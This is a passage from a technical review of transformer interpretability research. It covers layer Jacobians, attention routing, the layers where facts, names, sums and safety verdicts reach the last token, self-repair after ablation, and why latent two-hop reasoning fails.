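This fits the four stages better than the three phases. In both studies, the model starts turning information into a prediction near the middle, well inside a single phase of Mix-Compress-Refine.

### Layer Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked how a small change in the stream before a layer alters the stream after it. The matrix that describes this is the layer's Jacobian:

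$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

They computed it for 1,000 Wikipedia samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer, they compared the 64 input directions that have the strongest effects to the 64 output directions where those effects appear. The score is 1 if the matrix is symmetric, because the two sets then match, and about 0.016 if the layer rotates changes into unrelated directions.

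In Llama, the score rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, counting from 0. Early layers therefore turn a change into new directions, while late layers mostly preserve its direction. Much of this pattern comes from the residual connection, which contributes an identity matrix to every Jacobian. With the identity subtracted, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The late layers look symmetric because their own contribution is smaller relative to the identity, which agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later layers change the stream less.

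Multiplying the Jacobians shows how a small change passes through many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product by its effective rank, the exponential of the matrix-based entropy of its singular values. Llama's stream has 4,096 entries, but the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In OLMo, the effective rank for the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so the bottleneck is largely learned.

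Fernando and Guitchounts interpret this as a limit on how many independent features can pass from the input to the output. That interpretation is too strong, because effective rank gives most weight to the strongest directions. If one direction is amplified 10 times and 99 others pass through unchanged, the effective rank is about 20, even though all 100 get through. This bottleneck also differs from the compression valley, because it describes sensitivity to small changes rather than the spread of the token vectors, and it narrows most steeply across the early layers.

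### Routing rank

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) splits each head's table of attention scores into two parts. If the score from token $i$ to token $j$ is 3 and the score from $j$ to $i$ is 1, the symmetric part is 2 in both directions and the remainder is +1 from $i$ to $j$ and −1 from $j$ to $i$. The paper calls the remainder "routing", a narrower sense of the word than the movement of information between positions. The remainder's effective rank, here the sum of its singular values divided by the largest, indicates how many independent directional patterns a head uses.

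The paper's main result is that this rank rises with depth, but only in a special design that keeps the two parts separate and has no layer normalisation. In a 12-layer version, the rank was 2.0 in the first layer, 2.4–2.9 in the next ten and 4.05 in the last. This model also predicted text much worse than ordinary attention, with a perplexity of 37.4 compared with 27.9.

Ordinary models did not follow this rule. In Pythia 410M, the rank fell from 3.92 in the first layer to 2.00 in the last. In GPT-2 models, it dipped in the early-middle layers and then rose to a plateau. In an ordinary 12-layer model that Jamil and Kapadia trained, the rank peaked at layer 7, and simplifying attention in that layer did the most damage. The last two layers were among the less damaging ones to simplify, the reverse of the pattern in the special design.

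The measure has another weakness in causal models. The mask discards the score from an earlier token to a later one, so one of the two scores for each pair of tokens never affects the output. Both parts of the split depend partly on these unused scores.

### Where the boundaries fall

| Study | What it measured | Models | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | First token's length, entropy and sinks | Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma, Bloom and gpt-oss | About 20% and 85% |
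| Lad and colleagues | Deletion, swapping, local attention, neurons and logit lens | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi | After the early layers, about 50%, and near the last layer |
| Csordás and colleagues | Size, direction and later effects of each layer's addition | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | About 50% |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Layer Jacobians | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B | About 16% and 63% in Llama |
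| Jamil and Kapadia | Rank of the directional part of attention scores | GPT-2, BERT, Pythia 410M and a special design | None shared by all models |
| Tan and colleagues | Sources of the evidence for wrong answers | Qwen3-0.6B | Three groups of layers, set by the researchers |

A change near the middle has the broadest support, because Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues found it in different models and partly with different methods. Two of the measurements behind Mix-Compress-Refine also change at 40–60% of depth, where the other tokens' vectors begin to lengthen and multiple-choice accuracy begins to rise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues noticed the delay in accuracy but didn't make it a boundary, because they divided the phases where massive activations appear and disappear.

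The 85% boundary has less support. Csordás and colleagues saw the last few layers add more to the stream again, so some change does occur near the end. But Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in the Llama and Qwen models they measured disappeared only at 94–100% of depth. Refinement can start earlier if the other tokens' vectors have already grown to a comparable length, so its starting point depends on how small the difference in length must be before compression counts as over.

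## When facts and sums reach the last token

A language model predicts the next token from the last position's vector, so any information it uses from earlier in the text must reach that position by the last attention block. Researchers have measured which layers this information arrives in for several kinds of task.

### Recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Each prompt has a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation (the remaining words). They describe recall as three steps:

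1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. The last position of the prompt takes in the relation.
3. In the upper-middle layers, attention at the last position extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For the average of the subject's embeddings, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. In the upper layers it came close to 50%. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which could explain part of the rise. But the early feed-forward blocks clearly matter, because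 zeroing ten consecutive ones cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

For the other two steps, they used attention knockout in a sliding window of layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest falls in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. In GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same if the last position could still attend to the subject's final token, even when the rest of the subject was blocked.

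Attention selects the answer as well as moving it to the last position. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention block added a vector at the last position whose top-ranked token was the model's answer, compared with 31% for feed-forward blocks. That token's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so attention picked it out from many other associations. Giving attention an early-layer version of the subject's vector made such extractions up to 50% less common, so the third step depends on the first.

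*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) found the same transfer from subject to last position in the late-middle layers of Llama 3 and Mistral. The transfer also occurs in Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention. GPT-2 depended on the relation mostly in early layers and the Mamba models mostly in late ones, so the order of the second and third steps isn't universal.

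### Copying a name from the prompt

Knockout tests whether a group of layers is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient, meaning that it could do the job if no other layers could read the information. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using prompts that state a name, such as "Einstein", and then ask for it.

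The test for sufficiency has three runs:

1. Run the prompt with the real name up to the start of a chosen window of layers, and save the vector at the name's position.
2. Run the prompt with another token in place of the name, insert the saved vector at the start of the window, and save the last position's vector at the end of the window.
3. Insert that second vector into a fresh run without the real name, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

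Only the layers in the window can then pass the name to the last position. He and colleagues used windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers. No window in the first half of the model produced a correct name. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20, dropped around layer 24 for the two smaller window sizes, and recovered near the end. The best 12-layer windows succeeded almost every time.

Blocking attention to the name eight layers at a time gave similar results. It did the most damage just past the middle of the model and at the end, but did little around layer 24 in four of the five prompt formats.

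He and colleagues conclude that both groups of layers are necessary and sufficient, but these two results don't fully agree. If the last group could always copy the name by itself, losing the middle group shouldn't matter. The mismatch may be due to the two tests using different samples. The sufficiency test used only one-token names and left out prompts where the model already failed when the other words could not attend to the name.

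The early layers also help, although they don't copy the name. In the main sufficiency test, the last position could attend to the name's position only within the window. When He and colleagues also allowed this attention outside the window, success rose, especially for windows deep in the second half, even though the name's position then held a competing token. They infer that late layers can extract the name only if early layers have attended to the same place, but this is too strong, because some 12-layer windows had almost full success without that attention. The early attention may mark the position for later heads to return to, or it may keep the run closer to normal.

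The words after the name matter too. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name but still let the last position attend to it, almost half the answers identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the prompt formats, the model often gave a wrong answer altogether, and the last position's attention to the name fell sharply in late layers. Restoring the original attention weights brought back almost all the correct answers.

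However, those words seldom store the name. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong. Most exceptions were prompts with a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". In general, the surrounding words influence where the last position attends, and it then retrieves the name directly.

### A judgement that travels in two steps

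Information can also stop before it reaches the last token. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take an image and a request and judge whether the combination is safe. It used pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one small image region. With a picture of a cliff edge, for example, standing behind the railing is safe but standing beyond it is not.

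They patched vectors from the safe input into the unsafe run and measured how much of the safe verdict returned. In early layers, the verdict depended on the vectors at the changed word or image region, and in middle layers on those at the text that came after. Patching the last position had almost no effect at first, but from one layer onwards it restored 91–96% of the difference. This handoff layer was 44 or 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 or 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B, and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, which is 54–70% of the way through the models.

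Attention knockout showed the route the information took. The table gives the share of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts that remained after each knockout, as a range over the three models. Each knockout blocked attention in a window of about an eighth of the layers.

| Blocked connection | Pairs with one changed word | Pairs with one changed image region |
|---|---|---|
| Last position to the changed word, or to the whole image | At least 92% | At least 92% |
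| Text after it to the changed word, or to the whole image | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Last position to the text in between, around the handoff layer | 18–51% | 32–73% |

Blocking the direct connection between the evidence and the last position had little effect, even when Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did it in every layer. The information moved from the evidence to the text in between, and from there to the last position. For changed words, however, blocking both the direct connection and the connection to the text in between left only 12–20% of the difference, less than blocking the latter alone. The last position can apparently get some of the information directly when the usual route is blocked.

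A further experiment strengthened attention instead of blocking it. The models often recognised a hazard when asked about it but still judged the situation safe. In these cases, little information about the hazard had reached the text after the image. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues took the tenth of the image tokens that pushed this text most towards "unsafe" and multiplied the text's attention weights to them by 32 before normalisation. This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the alternatives they tried corrected at most 18. The same boost in later layers corrected only one, which is good evidence that the first step has to happen before the handoff.

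Facts, names and verdicts therefore take different routes. This may be because a verdict depends on both the image and the request, so the words of the request are a natural place to combine them, while a name only has to be passed along unchanged.

### The routing boundary in three-digit addition

Addition gives the clearest result. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Calculate: 412+231 = ". The tokeniser represents each number up to 1,000 as one token, so the model predicts the whole answer, 643, in one step. It gets about 99% of these sums right.

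Yan took two prompts with different sums and copied vectors from one run into the other. Suppose the second prompt is "Calculate: 150+274 = ". If copying the last position's vector from the first prompt changes the answer from 424 to 643, the first prompt's sum, that vector already determines the sum. If the answer changes only when the vectors at all the earlier positions are copied, information needed for the sum still has to move to the last position. The table shows how often the answer changed to the other prompt's sum.

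| Copied vectors | After layers 0–16 | After layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 0% | 100% |
| All earlier positions | About 99% | About 0% |

Layer 0 is the embedding. Control of the answer therefore moves to the last position between the outputs of layers 16 and 17.

This shows where the information is, but later layers might still need attention for something else. Yan tested this by setting attention's output to zero at every position from a chosen layer to the end of the model, using only sums that the model normally gets right. Accuracy was about 0% when attention was removed from layers 17 to 32, but at least 99.9% when it was removed from layers 18 to 32. Layer 17 is therefore the routing boundary for this task, the last layer where information has to move between positions.

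Yan's text and table differ by one layer. According to the text, removing attention from layer 17 onwards does no harm. The table's figures, given above, fit the patching results better, because the last position doesn't control the answer until layer 17 has run.

The vector at the boundary only has to contain enough information for the feed-forward blocks in the last 15 layers to compute the sum. In these layers, Yan could also change individual digits of the answer by editing the last position's vector.

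### Waiting and peeking

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had already looked for the least attention Llama 3 8B needs to do sums, mainly sums of three numbers. Their first test keeps the model from combining the numbers until later layers. For "42 + 20 + 15 =", they run the first several layers, then replace the vector at "20" with the average vector at that position over many prompts that also have 20 there but different numbers elsewhere. They do the same at every position. Each number's vector still encodes that number and that it is part of a sum, but loses any information about the other numbers.

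The model could wait for 15 layers with almost no loss, but failed if it waited for 16. The early layers therefore don't need to start adding the numbers.

The second test, called peeking, limits which positions can attend to which. After the 15 layers of waiting, Mamidanna and colleagues let the last position attend to every earlier token for only two layers. After that, it could attend only to itself and the first token. The same limit applied to all other positions throughout. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the prompts that the full model got right.

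The two layers are the 16th and 17th, or 15 and 16 in the paper, which counts from 0. This agrees with Yan's table on the last layer the task needs, but the studies differ on layer 16. In Yan's test, copying the earlier positions' vectors after layer 16 changed the answer about 99% of the time, so whatever had already arrived at the last position hardly mattered. But when Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention in layer 16 alone, accuracy fell substantially on all their tasks. The prompts differed, and Yan's numbering ends at 32 in some places and 31 in others, so the studies may not actually disagree.

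The result is narrow. The restricted model kept 85% of the full model's correct answers for sums of two numbers and 71% for products. It also did well on simple questions in words, but it kept only 0.5% of the correct answers for addition in word problems about cookies and 0.1% in short Python programs. Such problems may need attention between words in the early layers, which the waiting test removes, so these low scores don't show that their routing boundary is later.

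Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J had less distinct boundaries. The best compromise was to wait nine layers and then allow seven or eight layers of transfer, which kept only 62–65% of their correct answers for two-number addition. So the sharp boundary in Llama 3 isn't a general property of transformers, even for simple sums.

### When other layers compensate

Knockouts and ablations can make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the model compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using factual prompts. For each attention layer, they calculated how much its output directly adds to the logit of the model's answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far the logit fell.

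Ablating a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least as much as the layer directly adds to it, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual after attention in layer 18 was ablated. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit might lower the logit by only 0.6.

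Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. For the same head, the compensation could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that removing the head improved the prediction.

Normalising the final vector provides part of this repair without a backup head. Suppose the vector has an entry of 8 in the direction of the right answer and 6 in another direction, so its length is 10. If a head that contributed 2 to the first entry is removed, the vector becomes (6, 6), with a length of 8.49. After normalisation to length 1, the right answer's entry is 0.80 with the head and 0.71 without it. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have reduced it to 0.60. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.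 Setting a head's output to zero can shorten the vector so much that the right answer's logit rises, even though the head was helping.

The 70% figure from these experiments doesn't carry over directly to attention knockout, which removes connections rather than outputs. But knockout has the same problem, since the direct connection in the vision-language study seemed unnecessary until its alternative was also blocked.

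### Windows and abnormal runs

Blocking several consecutive layers makes it harder for neighbouring layers to compensate, but also makes the transfer harder to locate. If all the transfer took place in layer 17, every nine-layer window centred on layers 13 to 21 would include it, and the transfer would appear to happen gradually over nine layers. Blocking the relation in one layer at a time could locate the transfer more precisely, but in GPT-2 only wider windows had a noticeable effect. The relation may arrive over several layers, or other layers may compensate for the blocked one.

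A window of fixed width also covers a larger share of a smaller model's layers. Endy and colleagues used a nine-layer window throughout their main experiments, which was 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. Those models seemed much more sensitive to knockout than the larger ones, but looked more like them when the window was narrower. Yan's method removes every layer from a chosen point onwards, which avoids choosing a width, but it finds only the last layer the task needs, not the first.

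Edits can also push activations outside their normal range, making the model fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to make the model wait, including copying the embeddings straight to the end of the waiting period and letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. With each method, the restricted model got every answer wrong. The averaging test shows that the numbers don't need to interact in the first 15 layers, although any of these four results alone would suggest that they do.

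Abnormal runs can also look like improvements. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last position of a Mamba-1 model from reading itself in the last nine layers, the right answer's probability rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why. The test included only prompts that the model already got right, so an edit that simply made it more confident would have the same effect.

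He and colleagues avoided one source of disruption by setting attention weights to zero after the softmax instead of before it, which leaves the other weights unchanged. But blocking "red" this way in the "the red car" example leaves weights that add up to 0.335, while in a normal run of such a model they always add up to 1, so both methods cause some disruption.

Many CounterFact prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often also blocks the first token, which acts as an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest fall in probability from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20% when the first position was also blocked, and by less than 5% when it wasn't. The main peaks remained, but much of the broad early effect disappeared.

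### How little attention the transfer needs

These transfers take place in layers where most attention goes to the first token.

| Information | Model | Where the last position receives it | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a sum | Llama 3 8B | Layers 16–17 of 32 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Safety verdict | Three vision-language models | Around the handoff layer | 0.54–0.70 |
| Name in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Around layer 20 of 36, and near the end | About 0.56, and close to 1 |

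In Mix-Compress-Refine, all but the last of these fall in the compression phase, after the model has supposedly done most of its mixing. Gu and colleagues classed 99% of Llama 3 8B's heads as sink heads on ordinary text. The two findings are compatible because the model needs very little of its attention to compute a sum.

First, only one position has to receive the numbers, while a sink score averages over all positions. If nine positions give the first token a weight of 0.8 and the tenth gives it none, the head's score is still 0.72, far above the threshold of 0.3.

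The model also needs few heads for these sums. Layers 16 and 17 of Llama 3 8B have 64 heads in total. Mamidanna and colleagues removed the least important ones one at a time, and the full model still got 98.8% of three-number sums right with 59 removed. Three of the remaining heads each attended mainly to a different number. Suppose those five heads give the first token a weight of 0.1 and the other 59 give it 0.9. The average is then 0.84, so someone surveying average attention would correctly conclude that these layers attend mostly to the first token, but would miss the heads the model relies on for the sum.

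A head can do useful work even with most of its attention weight on a sink. One head in layer 26, counting from 0, regularly wrote the right answer to the last position although it attended mostly to the first token. The first token comes before the numbers and can't attend to them, so its vector is the same for every sum. The answer must have come from the small weight on other positions, probably the last position itself, which had the necessary information by then. This head strengthens an answer and doesn't transfer the numbers.

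The sink still matters, as Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token ruined the model's performance. Yet Yan removed all attention from the last 15 layers with almost no loss. This is probably because blocking the first token shifts its weight to other tokens and inflates the head's output, while removing attention sets that output to zero.

There must also be a lower limit on how much attention the last position needs. In the name-copying experiment, the model gave wrong answers when the last position's attention to the name fell too far, and recovered when He and colleagues restored it. Gradually reducing the weights of the few heads that read the numbers would show where that limit lies for a sum.

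## Two-step questions whose intermediate answer arrives too late

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two lookups, whereas each fact in the previous section took one. The model has to find that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first lookup and the subject of the second.

A model can fail a two-step question because it finds the intermediate answer after the layer that needs it. Suppose that only layer 10 stores the fact about Lennon's spouse, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. Layer 10 has already run by then, so it can't use the name. A later position doesn't help, because attention in layer 10 can only read what earlier positions held before that layer. But if the model writes out "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer as new tokens, and layer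 10 can use it. To study the problem, researchers make models answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate answer, and call this latent reasoning.

### Where each lookup happens

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they dropped questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own.

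To find the layer where each entity appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that decodes a vector with the model itself. They copied a vector from the question into a second prompt, which lists entities with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present in the layer the vector came from. The table gives the average first layer where they could decode the bridge entity at "Imagine" and the final answer at "is".

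| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct questions | Bridge, failed questions | Answer, correct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge (the intermediate answer) appeared before the final answer on average. The evidence that failures come from a late bridge is weaker. The bridge appeared later on failed questions than on correct ones in four models, but earlier in the other two. On failed questions, Llama 3 70B also had about 50 layers left after the bridge appeared, so it hadn't literally run out of layers. These averages exclude questions where Patchscopes never found the entity, and it never found the bridge in 22–59% of questions.

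Information from "Imagine" mostly reached the last position in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, the first sign of this transfer came at layer 10.2 on average for correct questions and 7.5 for failed ones, well before the bridge was decodable. The information may therefore have reached the last position too soon. But on failed questions, Biran and colleagues counted any change in the output after attention knockout as a sign of transfer, a looser test than they used for correct ones.

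When a question has more than two steps, the final answer can become decodable before the first intermediate answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was decodable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was decodable at the subject only from layer 5.6. They didn't find this reversal on two-step questions. A final answer that appears this early probably doesn't come from four lookups in sequence. The model may instead be recalling likely answers from the question as a whole, and Liu and colleagues propose a similar explanation.

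### Back-patching

If the early layers store facts that the later ones lack, passing the intermediate answer through the early layers again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this by saving a vector from a later layer, running the same question again, and inserting the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, copying a vector that represents Lennon from layer 15 into layer 8 would make it available to layer 10.

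This back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failed questions in models from 2023 and 2024, depending on the model and the position. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one of 496 attempts would succeed 39% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why the best of many tries is hard to interpret. Choosing the layers on one set of questions and testing them on another would give a fairer figure.

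In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at "is" worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the theory predicts. At "Imagine", the successful vectors came mostly from lower layers, which suggests that the extra processing helped with the first lookup. Some of the repairs therefore don't support the idea that the model could not look up the second fact. A follow-up, *Auto-Patching* (2025), kept the source and target layers five apart and found that accuracy peaked when the vector came from around layers 10 to 12.

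### How many layers k steps need

When all the facts are in the prompt, a transformer can take several steps in fewer layers than one might expect. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a repeated form of induction. Each step finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that follows it. In "baebcabebdea", one step from the final "a" leads to "b", and two steps lead to "c".

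They proved that a transformer with one head per layer and vectors of constant length can take $k$ steps with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. Eight steps therefore need only five layers. To see why, suppose that one step leads from position A to B, from B to C, and so on up to I. The two-layer induction circuit finds the next position for all of them at once. In each further layer, every position looks up where its current target points and adopts that as its new target.

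| After layer | Steps covered | A points to | C points to | E points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | B | D | F |
| 3 | 2 | C | E | G |
| 4 | 4 | E | G | I |
| 5 | 8 | I | – | – |

In the last row, A reaches I by reading the pointer E had already computed. Each layer doubles the reach because all positions compute in parallel.

Sanford and colleagues also proved that the depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ when the chain grows with the text and the layers aren't too wide. The proof assumes a widely used but unproved conjecture about how many rounds of messages separate computers need to tell one large ring from two smaller ones. Small trained models followed the same pattern, with four layers handling up to 4 steps, five up to 8 and six up to 16.

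The shortcut doesn't work for the "Imagine" question, because no position in the prompt holds the fact about Lennon's spouse. The model has to identify Lennon before it can look up that fact in its weights, unless it has memorised the combined answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions with two to four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

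A model with enough layers doesn't necessarily learn to use them, even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The same models almost always retrieved a birth year that the prompt stated directly. Training is the most plausible cause of this failure, since a lack of layers and the storage of facts in the wrong layers are both unlikely causes.

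### Recent models without written steps

Larger models have improved considerably at two-step questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested them on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

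None of the models did much better than chance with four steps. The scores are from the start of 2026, so newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain because Greenblatt couldn't turn off its reasoning, and instead discouraged it through the prompt and rejected any answer with visible reasoning.

High scores can also come from shortcuts, since a model may have seen the first entity and the answer together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. Greenblatt made such shortcuts less likely by linking unrelated facts through numbers.

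The difficulty comes mostly from doing lookups in sequence, not from the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% on questions that required adding two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, which a model can look up at the same time. Their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0% when they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum.

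Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%, and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. These filler tokens give the model more positions to work in, but no more layers, and information still can't return to an earlier layer. So at least some of the original failures must have had a cause other than the intermediate answer arriving too late, such as too little parallel computation to find that answer reliably.

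### Separating the explanations

A model that answers both single questions correctly could fail on the combined one because too few layers remain after the first lookup, those layers don't store the second fact, or the model saw too few combined questions in training. In the clearest test, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026, *Loop, Think, & Generalize*) trained small models on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. About 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training, and the main test combined pairs of these facts.

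An ordinary eight-layer model never learned to answer these two-step questions, however long it trained, even though the intermediate answer could be decoded. A model that ran the same four layers twice did learn to answer them. Both models applied eight layers and had the same kind of training data, so neither the number of layers nor a lack of combined questions can explain the difference. Because the second model reused its weights, the same facts were available in both passes. It also had fewer separate weights, which may have encouraged a more general solution.

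The amount of combined training still matters for ordinary models, because it determines which facts the later layers learn. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions. The models then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, even though they had seen the facts in other roles.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on an eight-layer model. When the model answers a one-step question, the first five layers find the answer and the rest only have to pass it to the output, so the later layers never need to learn the fact. To test this, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal vectors as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially without training on any new two-step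 questions. Combined training therefore isn't necessary if the later layers can learn the facts in another way.

### Reusing layers

Running the same layers repeatedly, known as looping, also helps with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained a model with eight loops on questions of up to 12 steps. With more loops at test time, it could answer questions of up to 19 steps. But too many loops made the right answer less certain and eventually reduced accuracy, a problem they call overthinking.

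Looping doesn't always give later layers the right input. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, with 500 entities that never appeared in two-step training questions. Their looped model scored only 8.3%. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1, but the vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to the bridge's token embedding. The second loop therefore received a vector quite unlike the embeddings from which it had learned the facts.

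They corrected this without further training, by mixing the vector $h$ with the normalised embedding $e_b$ of the most likely bridge:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha e_b$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy rose to 25.9%, and with $\alpha$ around 0.5 it approached 100%. The facts and the number of layers stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the remaining problem was the form of the bridge vector. Fu and colleagues then built the embedding into the loop, and the resulting model scored almost perfectly.

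Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their ordinary model. The bridge vector at layer 5 had a similarity of about 0 to the same entity's vector at layer 1, compared with 0.81 in a looped model. Their looped models could also answer questions in natural language, but accuracy was only 62–66% when neither fact had appeared in a two-step training question.

Other designs send information back without repeating the whole stack. *Back Attention* (2025) lets a lower layer attend to vectors that higher layers produced in a first pass, much like back-patching with learned connections. A one-layer model with this addition learned faster than an ordinary one-layer model. Connections that let later layers read vectors from earlier layers are less likely to solve this problem, because they provide those layers' outputs but not the facts in their weights. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised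 Thinking States* (2026) instead trains the model's intermediate states directly and reports two-step accuracy similar to that of written reasoning.

### Facts taught to larger models

The explanation from small models doesn't fully account for failures in larger ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training included two-step questions about some of the people. On two-step questions about the others, every model scored at chance unless it could write out the steps.

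If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50% if wrong order were the only cause of failure. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training layers 0–12 on the first facts and layers 12–24 on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance. The test was imperfect because the method weakened recall of single facts, and a later training stage updated every layer, so some facts may have moved to other layers.

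The same model did better when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, although it had learned the two facts separately. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference, but pretraining may have stored facts about real entities in several layers.

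They suggest that the model learns one representation of "Hay" for producing it as an answer and another for looking up facts about Hay. Fu and colleagues later measured and corrected this mismatch in small looped models. A direct test in Llama 3 8B would train layers 12–24 on the second facts again, using internal bridge vectors instead of names as input.

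## Following features from layer to layer

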